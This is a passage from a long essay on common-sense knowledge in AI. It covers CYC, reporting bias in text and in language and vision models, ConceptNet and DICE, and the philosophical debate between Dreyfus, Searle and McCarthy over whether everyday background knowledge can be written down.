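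Lenat expected CYC to make many of these choices itself, by copying the settings of a similar assertion or inferring them from the words used. An assertion that mentions a car, for example, probably concerns a time after the invention of cars. This should work well for dates, but it works less well for vampires, because the word suggests fiction, which is right for the student and wrong for the tourist. Lenat's answer was to keep adding rules for particular cases, which treats knowledge of which context applies as more common sense for someone to enter. Guha had taken much the same approach to conflicting defaults.

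McCarthy also wanted programs to be able to step outside whatever context they were in. People imagined weightlessness long before anyone travelled in space, although Jules Verne wrongly thought that travellers to the moon would feel the earth's pull until a turning point and the moon's pull after it. In McCarthy's notation, a program can always move to an outer context and drop an assumption there, such as that things fall. He did not say how a program would determine when to do this.

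## Why people and texts leave the obvious unsaid

Encyclopedias, expert interviews and volunteers' website entries omit most of the assumptions that builders need for default rules and contexts. The philosopher Paul Grice described the main reason in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Under his maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, so they leave out whatever the hearer can supply.

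Hearers expect speakers to leave out the obvious, so stating it can mislead them. If a passenger remarks that the pilot is sober this morning, the other passengers will assume there was a reason to mention it and wonder whether the pilot is sometimes drunk.

Because people follow this maxim, the most widely shared facts are the hardest to collect. Encyclopedia editors include the fact that blast furnaces use coke, which some readers don't know, but omit the fact that half a piece of coke is still coke, which every reader knows. Experts likewise tell an engineer only what an intelligent adult might not know about their subject. The maxim applies less clearly to volunteers, because a project can ask them directly for obvious facts.

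### Counting what people mention

In 2013, many programs that learned general knowledge from text assumed that the more often people write something, the more likely it is to be true. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme tested this assumption against facts that everyone knows. They counted short phrases in about a trillion words of web text that Google had collected around 2006. They also used KNEXT, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "A person may have eyes". It had extracted 73 million different claims from books, newspapers, Wikipedia and blogs.

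Nearly everyone has both eyes and a spleen, but phrases such as "her eyes" occurred about 390 times as often as phrases such as "her spleen". In KNEXT's extractions, the ratio was almost 600 to 1. The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. The phrase "won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

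For traffic accidents, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the counts with official American figures for 2006. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions of such crashes | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough because the web pages cover crashes from many years and countries. Still, a program that judged danger by counting mentions would rate planes as much more dangerous than motorcycles, even though motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile.

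Gordon and Van Durme called this gap between the world and descriptions of it reporting bias. It is the same kind of selection that fills a database with famous people, applied to events and properties. They illustrated it with Lenat's remark, in a 1999 Austin Chronicle article, that CYC once "concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous" because all the people it contained from earlier times were. So the fame story does come from Lenat, and is probably not just the friends story altered for a new audience. The usual retelling leaves out the date, though the date makes the error easier to understand. If the dead people in the knowledge base came from history and the living ones from the office, it could have produced both mistakes.

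Grice's maxim explains only part of the bias, since people also want to be interesting. They mention brown hair more often than red (595,000 times against 383,000) because they care what others look like, though they still mention red hair far more often than its rarity would suggest. They hardly ever mention a scratch on someone's arm, which is unusual but trivial. A program therefore can't correct the bias by assuming that whatever people seldom mention is common.

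Some knowledge may never be stated. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include the facts that solid objects tend to keep their shape and that you can't grab something out of reach. People are born knowing such things or learn them before they can talk.

Text does contain indirect evidence for some unstated facts. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person normally has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often do. Researchers at Oregon State University also learned from omissions. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen and gives no birthplace probably means that the person was born in Canada, because being born in Egypt, for example, would have been worth mentioning. These methods don't completely solve the problem. Gordon and Van Durme noted that "plane that crashed" is much more common than "plane that landed", even when writers refer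 to a plane only to identify it.

### Asking volunteers

Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab, directly asked the public to state the obvious. Push Singh's *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* described the project's choice of plain English over formal logic, so contributors needed no training. They could type sentences freely or fill in structured forms. Between 1999 and 2016, more than 15,000 people entered over a million English statements. The researchers used these to build ConceptNet, a network that links concepts through relations such as "used for" and "part of".

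Contributors were asked on the home page for things that people understand so well that they take them for granted. According to *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005), only about 47 per cent of the statements in an early evaluation were general ones, such as "Dew is wet". Another 16 per cent were specific facts that can be found in an atlas, such as "Eritrea is part of Africa". Contributors may have found it hard to type sentences that no human reader would need.

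The gaps were worse than the stray geography. Chalier, Razniewski and Weikum (2020), in *Joint Reasoning for Multi-Faceted Commonsense Knowledge*, looked up hyenas in ConceptNet. Apart from classifications and information about the word, the only statement they found was that hyenas laugh a lot. That statement is reasonable, but a program that relied on the entry would lack basic facts, such as that hyenas eat.

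Chalier and colleagues argued that collections like ConceptNet run together four properties that a statement can have:

- A statement is plausible if it holds for at least some members of a class in some circumstances. Lions drink milk, but only as cubs.
- It is typical if it holds for most members in most circumstances, as eating meat does for lions.
- It is remarkable if it sets the class apart from closely related ones. Lions live in prides and other big cats do not.
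- It is salient if most people would mention it unprompted when asked about the class.

Background assumptions are mostly facts that are typical but not salient, such as that hyenas drink water. Volunteers mostly think of salient facts, such as that hyenas eat carcasses.

DICE, the program that Chalier and colleagues built, scores each statement separately on each property. It estimates starting scores from the collection's confidence figures, word statistics and related evidence, then adjusts them using weighted rules. For example, anything typical must be plausible, and anything both typical and remarkable is salient. Stronger evidence can override a rule, and the program looks for the scores that best fit the rules and evidence together.

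An entry on the DICE website of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics shows how badly the starting scores need adjusting. "Disposable razors are used to shave" scores 0.77 for typical and 0.27 for remarkable, which is sensible, since other razors shave too. But it scores only 0.08 for plausible, even though anything typical must also be plausible. For razors in general, shaving a cat scores 0.67 for typical, while shaving your face scores 0.31.

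To test the final rankings, Chalier and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of statements about the same subject and asked which was more typical. DICE's scores agreed with the crowdworkers 65 per cent of the time, but ConceptNet's confidence scores agreed only 39 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The test set had only about 60 pairs for each property, so ConceptNet's low result could partly be due to chance, but TupleKB, a collection drawn from web text about science, did no better, at 37 per cent. A program that used the confidence scores in ConceptNet or TupleKB to decide what is typical would probably have done worse than one that chose at random.

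### The colour of bananas

Language models learn to predict words from large amounts of text rather than looking up how often a statement occurs, so they could in principle pick up facts that nobody states. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated Gordon and Van Durme's experiments on three models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, comparing the scores the models gave to various actions with how often people do them in a lifetime.

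The models gave some probability even to actions that the phrase counts missed, and they improved on the counts for blinking and eating. But they were further from the truth overall: on a measure of distance where zero is a perfect match, the raw counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08 and the other two 3.77. BERT greatly overestimated how often people die. Shwartz and Choi suspected this was because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about historical figures who have died. When they prompted the largest GPT-2 to say what happened after a man turned on a tap, one continuation was "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

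Colours allow a cleaner test, because people agree on the right answers. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects have each of eleven colours, then compared the answers with text. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour before the names of things that come in any colour, such as shirts, about 20 per cent of the time, but do so under 6 per cent of the time for things with one usual colour, such as carrots, as Grice's maxim would predict.

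The colour that books mention most often for an object was correct for only 43.9 per cent of the single-colour objects. RoBERTa, the best text-only model that Paik and colleagues tested, was correct for 42.9 per cent. Models trained on both pictures and text did better but still showed some bias.

A year later, larger models gave a different result. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and PaLM on the same objects. Both are text-only models with over 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After seeing five worked examples, GPT-3 got 82.3 per cent of the single-colour objects right and PaLM 80.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and judged only one a clear mistake, that picnic baskets are red. They attributed the rest to ambiguous questions or to how the dataset was made.

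Without the examples, PaLM scored 53 per cent. Five examples can't have taught it the colours of nearly 200 objects, so it must have had some of that knowledge already. The examples probably showed it what sort of answer to give. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the models had inferred the knowledge from indirect evidence or had memorised longer passages that state it. A large enough body of text will include language lessons and picture books, where people do write that bananas are yellow.

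### What models know and what they expect people to say

Training language models on more text has not removed the bias from their expectations about how people write. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) studied descriptions of people, where writers tend to mention whatever departs from an assumed norm. In 20 billion words of online news, "Black" came before 1.6 per cent of uses of "woman" and "white" before 0.48 per cent, although white women far outnumber Black women in the United States, where most of the sources were based.

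They then took 28,500 ordinary sentences containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man", inserted words for race, sexuality or disability, and measured how much more or less predictable each sentence became. They ran the race test on BERT, RoBERTa and another small model, and the sexuality and gender identity test on the newer Mistral, Llama and Gemma. Both groups of models showed signs of the human pattern. In the race test, the effect was especially strong for Asian women.

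This is compatible with the good results on colours, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked what colour most bananas are. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez measured which sentences the models predicted people would write, and a model that predicts books well should predict "green banana" more often than "yellow banana". People handle both without confusion. Programs go wrong when they use knowledge of what people write to answer questions about what things are usually like, as the programs that Gordon and Van Durme criticised did.

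### Pictures and their captions

Pictures show much of what writers leave out, but most image-trained models learn from pictures paired with captions, and people leave the obvious out of captions too. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to mention that it shows 37 people. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION, a collection of two billion captions from the web, for words about position, number, negation and time. They checked samples by hand to exclude phrases such as "right of way". They then tested models on simple pictures, such as one household object under another, a test on which people score 100 per cent.

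| What the caption would have to mention | Share of LAION captions | Large CLIP model, trained on LAION | OpenAI's o1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of") | 0.1% | 26.0% | 97.6% | 25% |
| What is absent ("not") | 0.1% | 13.2% | 64.7% | 25% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 59.0% | 97.0% | 50% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 60.0% | 88.2% | 11.1% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of the captions. CLIP scored below chance on negation because it tended to ignore the word "not". Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models that varied in size and amount of training data. The larger models were no better at position or time, and only slightly better at negation. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help overall, which suggests that speakers of those languages leave out the same things.

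The conclusion that scale alone won't solve the problem is convincing for CLIP. It is less certain for commercial models, whose makers don't disclose the training data. The high scores of o1, a 2024 model, show that models can learn most of these skills, but not whether scale or data collected for the purpose made the difference.

Even a model that has learned what is normal can go wrong when a picture shows something else. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on pictures of objects in unexpected colours, and most were right only about 30 per cent of the time. The researchers thought it more likely that the models had attached a colour to the wrong object, or that the usual colour had interfered, than that they had failed to see the colours. If interference was the cause, this mistake was the opposite of the one RoBERTa made when it ranked green as the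 usual colour of bananas.

Pictures can also distract models. *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* (2026) describes a test in which two image-trained models from 2023 were given everyday questions with computer-generated illustrations. The models answered poorly, and the researchers suspected that they gave more weight to the scene than to the question.

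Kamath and colleagues had more success by changing what they asked people to write. They paid people to caption 100 photographs. Under the standard instructions for a well-known dataset, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for such details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. They then gave a model further training on 26,000 examples, 39 per cent of which involved counting, to see whether this much extra information would help. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain was small, but the extra training was brief.

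Open Mind had asked its volunteers for anything obvious, while these instructions listed the kinds of detail to include. The captions improved only in the kinds listed. Those written under two sets of instructions to include numbers and positions had more of both, but at most one in a hundred described what came before or after. Whoever writes the instructions still has to notice each kind of missing information first, as CYC's builders did when they went back over the article on coke.

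## Whether background understanding can be written down

People write down more of what they take for granted when someone asks them the right questions. It is less clear whether they could ever write down enough for a program to rely on. Critics and defenders of CYC argued about this for years, and they often failed to separate three claims that need different evidence.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought background knowledge was finite but laborious to enter. In 1987 they estimated that writers can assume their readers know many hundreds of thousands of things, perhaps a few million, such as how many tyres a car has and what happens if you fall asleep while driving. If they were right, most of CYC's errors should come from missing facts, as when it apparently did not know that people die without food. A builder could fix each error permanently by entering the missing fact, and such errors would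 become rarer as the knowledge base grew.

A gloomier view is that people can state any particular part of the background but could never state all of it. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued this about machine translation in 1960, saying that the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite. CYC's mistake about the melted statue would support this view if the builders kept finding new exceptions about as fast as they entered the old ones.

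The most radical claim is that nobody can state the background because it does not consist of facts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing this criticism of AI in 1965. The claim would gain support if a knowledge base still produced errors after its builders had entered every relevant fact anyone could think of. The closest evidence in CYC's record is Pratt's suspicion that the program "didn't know what it knew". It may have contained the fact about food without being able to identify it as relevant to the question.

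The stories about fame and Lenat's friends do not help to choose between these claims, because a single assertion about how people got into the knowledge base would have made both mistakes much less likely.

### Dreyfus on CYC

Dreyfus (1992) discussed CYC at length in a new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a book he had first published twenty years earlier. The television series in which Lenat told the razor story had recently cut back and forth between interviews with the two men. Lenat gave CYC a 60 per cent chance of success, and Dreyfus felt that he himself had come across as ill-informed.

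His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To use a statement sensibly, a program has to determine when it is relevant and when it has an exception.
2. People can do this because of a background that consists mostly of skills and bodily habits, not of further facts.
3. If programmers replace those skills with rules for applying the facts, the program needs more background to apply the rules.
4. Therefore no collection of facts and rules, however large, will give a program common sense.

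Dreyfus wrote that nobody had shown this kind of AI to be impossible, but that it had reached a dead end and there was no reason to think it could succeed. He thought it would very probably be over by the end of the century.

### Exceptions without end

To support the first step, Dreyfus used a children's story that Eugene Charniak, an MIT student, had written for a program to interpret. Penny and Janet are shopping for Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a kite, but Penny objects that Jack already has one and "will make you take it back". Readers understand that "it" means the new kite. To work this out, a program might use the rule that people who already have a thing don't want another.

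The rule fails for dollar bills, cookies and marbles, and these exceptions have their own exceptions. One cookie is plenty if it is three feet across. A thousand marbles are too many for most children, though not for a marble fanatic. A story about marbles would not mention that they are an exception, because every reader knows it, so somebody would have to enter that fact into the knowledge base in advance.

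McCarthy replied that nobody has to foresee every exception before using a rule. In *The rationalist approach to AI*, McCarthy (1986) imagined an engineer adding to a database a law against attempting to bribe a public official. Twenty years later, a man offers $5,000 to someone he believes to be the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles to get rid of a drunk-driving conviction. His lawyer argues that the governor never signed the commissioner's papers, so the man had not tried to bribe a public official. The engineer need not have foreseen this, because the database can assume by default that the law is unambiguous in each case until someone shows an ambiguity. McCarthy said he got the idea from Dreyfus, who had written about people's tolerance of ambiguity.

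This works in court because a lawyer has a strong incentive to point out the problem. Nobody points it out in the marbles case, so a program with only the rule about kites would conclude that a child with one marble wants no more. A default rule lets a program act on incomplete knowledge, but the program will go wrong more often when the missing exceptions are common.

How often each exception comes up matters more than whether the list of exceptions ends. Suppose the most common exception accounts for half of a rule's failures, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on without end. Ten entries then prevent all but about one in a thousand of the failures. Now suppose the shares shrink more slowly, with the kth exception accounting for 1/(k(k + 1)) of the failures, which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. After n entries, 1/(n + 1) of the failures remain, so the builders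 would need 999 entries to get down to one in a thousand and 999,999 to get down to one in a million. Both lists are endless, but the first needs little work, while the second could occupy a large staff for decades.

Lenat and colleagues were counting on something like the first list. The marbles example doesn't show that they were wrong, because Dreyfus gave no estimate of how quickly his exceptions become rare.

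Bar-Hillel's argument that people know infinitely many facts is weaker, and Dreyfus himself explained why. A program can derive an unlimited number of facts from a finite store, so it does not have to store every fact it can use. For example, if the four assertions about Napoleon and Wellington are joined by the rule that every mother is a person, the engine can conclude that Napoleon had a mother, that she had a mother, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel had shown at most that machine translation was impractical with the computers of the time, but had written as if it were impossible.

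McCarthy eventually accepted, in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006), that many concepts can be elaborated without end, but he denied that this was fatal. A child buying a lemon knows enough to tell lemons from the other fruit in that shop, and nobody, not even a botanist, knows everything about lemons. McCarthy wanted programs to start with a simple version of a concept and accept refinements when they needed them. This is a sensible reply to the demand for completeness, but a program must still recognise when the simple version is no longer good enough, which CYC failed to do with the statue.

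### Steak, grass and water

John Searle, another philosopher at Berkeley, reached a similar view by thinking about ordinary requests. *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati 2002) discusses two of his examples. In one, a restaurant customer orders a steak with fried potatoes and takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the meal to the customer's house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into the customer's pockets. The customer says none of this, but a waiter who did any of these things would not have carried out the order.

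Searle's other example is the word "cut". Someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife has not done as asked, and neither has someone who is told to cut a cake and runs a lawnmower over it. Searle held that "cut" has the same literal meaning in both requests. What counts as cutting differs because people assume different things about lawns and cakes.

CYC's builders could have entered mowing and slicing as separate actions, just as they gave turkey the bird and Turkey the country separate symbols. They would then have needed more symbols for cutting hair, cloth and so on, and "cut the grass" would still not always have meant mowing it. Recanati imagines a business that slices grass into strips for customers who want a lawn in a hurry. An employee there who was told to cut the grass and mowed it would be making a mistake.

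Searle argues that making the request longer does not solve the problem, because the added words also need interpreting. Even if the customer asks the waiter to bring the steak to this table on a plate, the order still does not specify that it must arrive today.

Searle had earlier held that a speaker can say whatever they can mean. Jerrold Katz, a philosopher of language, defended much the same principle and thought people leave things out mainly to save time. In Katz's example, "Thank God, he's gone" stands in for a long sentence about the man who has just asked a stupid question and left the room. On this view, the background is a longer text that could be written out but hasn't been, which is close to how Lenat thought of it. Searle maintained that his later examples were consistent with his old principle. Recanati finds this hard to accept unless the principle covers only hints and figures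 of speech, not the literal content of a sentence.

Searle's examples are much stronger evidence that the background is endless than that it cannot be stated. He stated each of his assumptions about the steak in plain English. A builder would not need separate entries to rule out a steak encased in concrete or stuffed into the customer's pockets, because both assumptions follow from the fact that people order food in restaurants to eat it there. That generalisation has exceptions, such as takeaway meals, but it rules out an unlimited number of absurd deliveries in one sentence.

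Searle also believed that assumptions of this kind rest on abilities that are not themselves assumptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* describes these abilities as skills that people cannot reduce to rules, and notes that fewer philosophers share this part of his view.

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores drew a similar lesson in their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. Winograd's move to the critics' side was important because he had written SHRDLU, a celebrated program that moved simulated blocks in response to English commands. In one of the book's examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. Another says yes and, when asked where, replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty, though it might help someone who wants to know why the refrigerator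 is damp. Winograd and Flores concluded that no definition of "water" settles what the question means, because that depends on what the speakers are trying to do. In a later essay, *Thinking machines*, Winograd blamed AI's difficulties on its philosophy, which he called "patchwork rationalism".

McCarthy especially liked the question about the refrigerator. In a note called *Winograd's vagueness*, he admitted that some of the book's examples were a problem for the formal methods AI researchers had used so far. He expected that handling them would take much more work on default reasoning, and perhaps a formal treatment of contexts. A builder could enter one context for drinking and another for humidity, but the program would still have to work out which one the user had in mind, as it did with vampires in Transylvania.

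### Skill and the body

As the second step of his argument, Dreyfus had to show that the background consists of something other than facts, not just that assumptions were missing. Much of his evidence came from his brother Stuart's account of how people acquire skills. In that account, chess beginners follow explicit rules about piece values and control of the centre, while grandmasters look at the board and see what to do. Feigenbaum had argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to saying that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

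He thought everyday life was full of such expertise. People who walk into a familiar kind of room ignore the dust, unless they are cleaners, and don't notice whether the windows are open unless the room is hot. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had described gift-exchanging societies in which someone who immediately returns an identical object insults the giver. The return gift must be different and come later, and members of the society simply know when to give it.

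A defender of CYC can accept all this and deny that it matters, because a program can answer questions about gifts without being able to give them, just as people who cannot swim know that swimmers get wet. Acquiring common sense may require skills that stating it does not. Bourdieu, for example, stated the rule about identical gifts in one sentence.

Dreyfus acknowledged in 1979 that anyone who cites facts to show that the background can't be described has already described those facts. No single example can therefore establish that the background can't be stated. He could still argue that stating a fact leaves out the knowledge needed to apply it. For example, "Wait a suitable time before returning a gift" is true, but it helps only people who already know how long is suitable.

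Rough knowledge is often enough to avoid absurd mistakes. A program with Bourdieu's sentence in its store would not recommend handing the same vase straight back, even if it could not tell whether to wait a week or a month. Dreyfus pointed out that someone with a fine social sense can invent a new kind of gift that everyone afterwards recognises as exactly right, and he doubted that a database could make sense of such a gift. He may have been right, but that is a much higher standard than avoiding absurd mistakes.

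The two sides also argued about Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not read braille with her hands, but she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Lenat's side took this to show that common sense does not require an active body. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer, because she had feelings, talked expertly with other people and had a body that others moved around the world. His reply is fair, but it concerns how she acquired her knowledge, not whether somebody could have written it down. Language models have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge without a body, which counts against Dreyfus on this point. But nobody entered that knowledge as explicit statements, so they do not vindicate Lenat either.

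Lenat and Feigenbaum came close to conceding the importance of the body. They noticed that the lead story in the Wall Street Journal one morning in April 1987 was full of metaphors. Texaco had "lost" a legal "battle", and the Supreme Court had "dismantled" its protection and pushed it to the "brink" of bankruptcy. They believed that such metaphors eventually rest on a few physical ideas, such as up, down, pain, cold and birth. Dreyfus was struck that people know all of these by having bodies, and that this did not seem to bother Lenat.

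The builder of a knowledge base can record, as dictionaries do, that calling someone a block of ice means the person is unemotional, and a program can use that entry without having felt cold. New metaphors are harder to handle this way. Searle argued that no list of the properties of ice would lead a program from ice to an unemotional person, because a block of ice is not unemotional in the sense that a person is.

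McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, observed that people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do, so a grandmaster who notices no intermediate steps may still be going through some. This is a good reason not to rely on experts' impressions of how they think, but it does not show that the hidden steps resemble sentences in a knowledge base. McCarthy allowed that AI might need other processes besides logical inference.

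### Rules for applying rules

The third step of Dreyfus's argument bears most directly on how CYC worked. Lenat's example of the box in the pen came from Bar-Hillel, who had used it to argue that machines would never translate well. Both men thought readers relied on the usual sizes of boxes and pens. Dreyfus had already argued in the 1972 first edition of his book that knowing the sizes was not enough. If someone whispered "The box is in the pen" in a James Bond film, "pen" could well mean a writing pen. The sizes are the same in the film, but their significance has changed, so a program must recognise the situation before it can use the facts.

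To recognise a situation, a program has to pick out the features that matter and ignore others, such as the temperature or the number of insects in the room. Dreyfus argued that only a broader situation can determine which features matter. The program would then have to recognise that broader situation too, and so on without end, unless it began from some ultimate situation that needed no interpretation. He thought people avoid this regress because they are always in a situation already, and that a programmer has no way to put a program into one.

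Lenat's remedy was to enter more knowledge about how to use knowledge. He proposed waiting until CYC could find useful analogies through long searches, then studying what people know that lets them skip most of the search, and adding that too. Dreyfus objected that this would only give the program more facts to search through, and might make things worse. People find relevant information more easily the more they know about a subject, while programs tend to slow down as they store more facts.

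That is not true of every program. Feigenbaum had helped to build DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum reported how many possible structures it had to consider for one compound, C20H43N, as its builders added more kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
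| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Adding knowledge to DENDRAL left it with almost nothing to search. But chemists had chosen all of that knowledge for its one task, so the program never had to determine whether a rule was relevant. CYC's builders could not select knowledge this way, because CYC was supposed to answer questions about anything.

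The endless regress is easier to avoid than Dreyfus suggested. Lewis Carroll described a similar one in 1895. His tortoise accepts A and "if A, then B", but refuses to accept B until Achilles writes down a further premise saying that B follows. The tortoise then asks for another premise to connect that one, and Achilles never finishes. The regress stops if one draws the conclusion instead of adding another premise. An inference engine can do this because its programmers built it to infer B from A and "if A, then B", without looking up a further rule about how to apply the conditional.

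Lenat and Feigenbaum relied on the same idea, holding that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge and that an ordinary program can apply them without further instructions. If so, the third step is false as it stands, because a rule sometimes needs only a procedure to apply it, not further background. People can't draw on an endless series of background assumptions either, because their brains are finite.

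However, a procedure that stops may still select the wrong facts. One that fetched every stored fact about water would finish quickly and might well report the eggplant. Dreyfus's remaining objection is a doubt that any fixed procedure could pick out relevant facts from millions of statements well enough. This doubt is serious, but only building and testing such procedures could settle it. Dreyfus did not think that machines in general were bound to fail, and he regarded neural networks, which learn responses from examples without stored rules, as a more plausible explanation of how people cope.

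Stopping the regress in this way is a problem for Lenat, because if a procedure does the selecting, some of the program's common sense is in the procedure and not in the knowledge base. McDermott made a related complaint in *A Critique of Pure Reason*. He had supported writing down everyday knowledge as logical axioms first and working out later how a program would use them. He came to think that this made sense only if most everyday reasoning was deduction or close to it, and he no longer believed that it was. He concluded that researchers would have to write programs, since axioms alone could not show how anyone reasons with them. This is a criticism of logic as a method, and it is compatible with all three claims about the background. A programmer who builds an assumption into a procedure has also written it down, though in a form that is harder to inspect.

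McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, answered an earlier version of McDermott's paper and granted that McDermott had found real difficulties. He discussed an example from Vladimir Lifschitz, another researcher on default reasoning, that resembles McDermott's story of the gun. A program plans to put block A on block B, then B on a third block, C. Each move normally succeeds, but B cannot move once A is on top of it. People see at once that the first move will work and the second will fail. Default reasoning also allows the opposite, in which the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds. In logic, "if the first succeeds, the second fails" is equivalent to "if the second succeeds, the first fails", so the formula does not show which success is the reason for which failure. McCarthy had no general solution, but said he would carry on with logic even if things were as bad as McDermott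 thought, "largely because that's what I know how to do".

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, criticised Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) for jumping from a broad intuition, that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge, to detailed engineering plans, with very little in between to explain what gives a symbol in a computer its meaning. He thought a symbol's meaning depended partly on how the system used it and in what circumstances. On that view, nobody can tell how much common sense a million sentences contain without considering the program that uses them.

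Lenat and Feigenbaum's general answer to doubts about their project was that AI is an empirical inquiry, in which researchers must test their ideas by experiment on large problems. This is a reasonable response to a purely philosophical argument, provided that some result of the experiment would count as failure. Their estimate of a few million things provides one possible test. By 2025 CYC contained about 30 million assertions, according to Liu, and the take-off had not come. This is evidence against the estimate but doesn't refute it, because a single thing that people know may take many assertions to express.

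### What one absurd conclusion can prove

An absurd conclusion on its own proves very little about any of these claims, because all three predict that a half-finished knowledge base will produce some. Dreyfus conceded in a letter to the New York Review of Books that a catalogue of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible. McCarthy similarly argued that it was too early to infer from researchers' lack of success with common sense that nobody could succeed, since they had formulated the problem in the 1950s and did not work out default reasoning until the late 1970s. He also complained that the critics' supposed proofs were "merely appeals to intuition". That complaint is fair, but he gave no detailed argument for his own later statement that their whole method must be wrong.

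The famous stories are especially poor evidence that background understanding cannot be written down. An absurd conclusion makes a good anecdote only if the listener can see which fact the program lacked, such as that statues need a shape, and a builder can then enter that fact. People would seldom repeat an error that nobody could explain in words. The surviving stories would therefore tend to make CYC's problems look like missing facts even if Dreyfus was right.

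The melted statue shows that CYC did not yet have enough common sense about statues, but nobody needed much persuading of that. It does not refute the claim that such knowledge can be written down, because that claim allows for gaps in what CYC had been given. Similarly, when CYC answered a question sensibly, it showed that somebody had managed to state the knowledge needed for that question, but not whether anyone could do so for the rest.

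To tell the three claims apart, researchers would have to choose many questions in advance and put them to the program repeatedly as the store grew. If the background is finite, the error rate should eventually fall close to zero. If it is endless but the builders can state each part, the rate should keep falling, though perhaps so slowly that continuing would be impractical. If part of it cannot be stated, the rate should level off however much they add. Over a few years, a slow decline would be hard to distinguish from a levelling off. Lenat and colleagues had a similar measure in 1985, the number of new common-sense entries that each encyclopedia article required. They expected this number to fall steeply, but Lenat did not say in his progress report ten years later whether it had.

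## Tests of whether CYC's common sense prevented errors

A large stock of everyday facts could keep programs from making obvious mistakes, as Lenat claimed, even if it fell well short of covering everything people take for granted. Cycorp researchers described this more practical goal in *Common Sense Reasoning* and expected almost all software to benefit. For example, common sense would protect expert systems against user error and deliberate fraud, and would let spreadsheets check their data for consistency.

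The claim that common sense works as a safeguard depends on four premises:

1. Obvious errors mostly come from missing everyday facts.
2. A finite stock of facts covers most of the cases that come up.
3. The program finds the relevant fact in time to use it.
4. New facts do not bring in new errors as fast as they remove old ones.

One program diagnosed measles in a rusty car. For CYC's common sense to prevent this mistake, the mistake must come from lacking a fact, such as that only living things fall ill. The builders must have entered that fact, although none of them was thinking of cars, and the engine must reach it before the program prints a diagnosis. The new rule must also cause no problems elsewhere, such as stopping a pathologist from recording which disease a dead patient had.

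CYC's common sense could work fairly well at each step and still prevent fewer than half of a program's obvious errors. Cycorp never published real figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that missing facts cause 70 per cent of the obvious errors, that CYC contains the needed facts for 80 per cent of those, and that its engine finds the fact in time in 80 per cent of the covered cases. CYC would then prevent about 45 of every 100 obvious errors. If it also introduced 15 new ones, the net reduction would be 30.

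### Whether missing facts cause the errors

Common sense would clearly prevent some errors. Lenat (1995) gave the example of translating a sentence into Japanese, which has separate words for cold and hot water. In the sentence, Mary pours water into a kettle and, when the kettle whistles, pours the water into her teacup. A translator has to use the word for cold water first and the word for hot water second, which requires knowing that a kettle whistles when its water boils.

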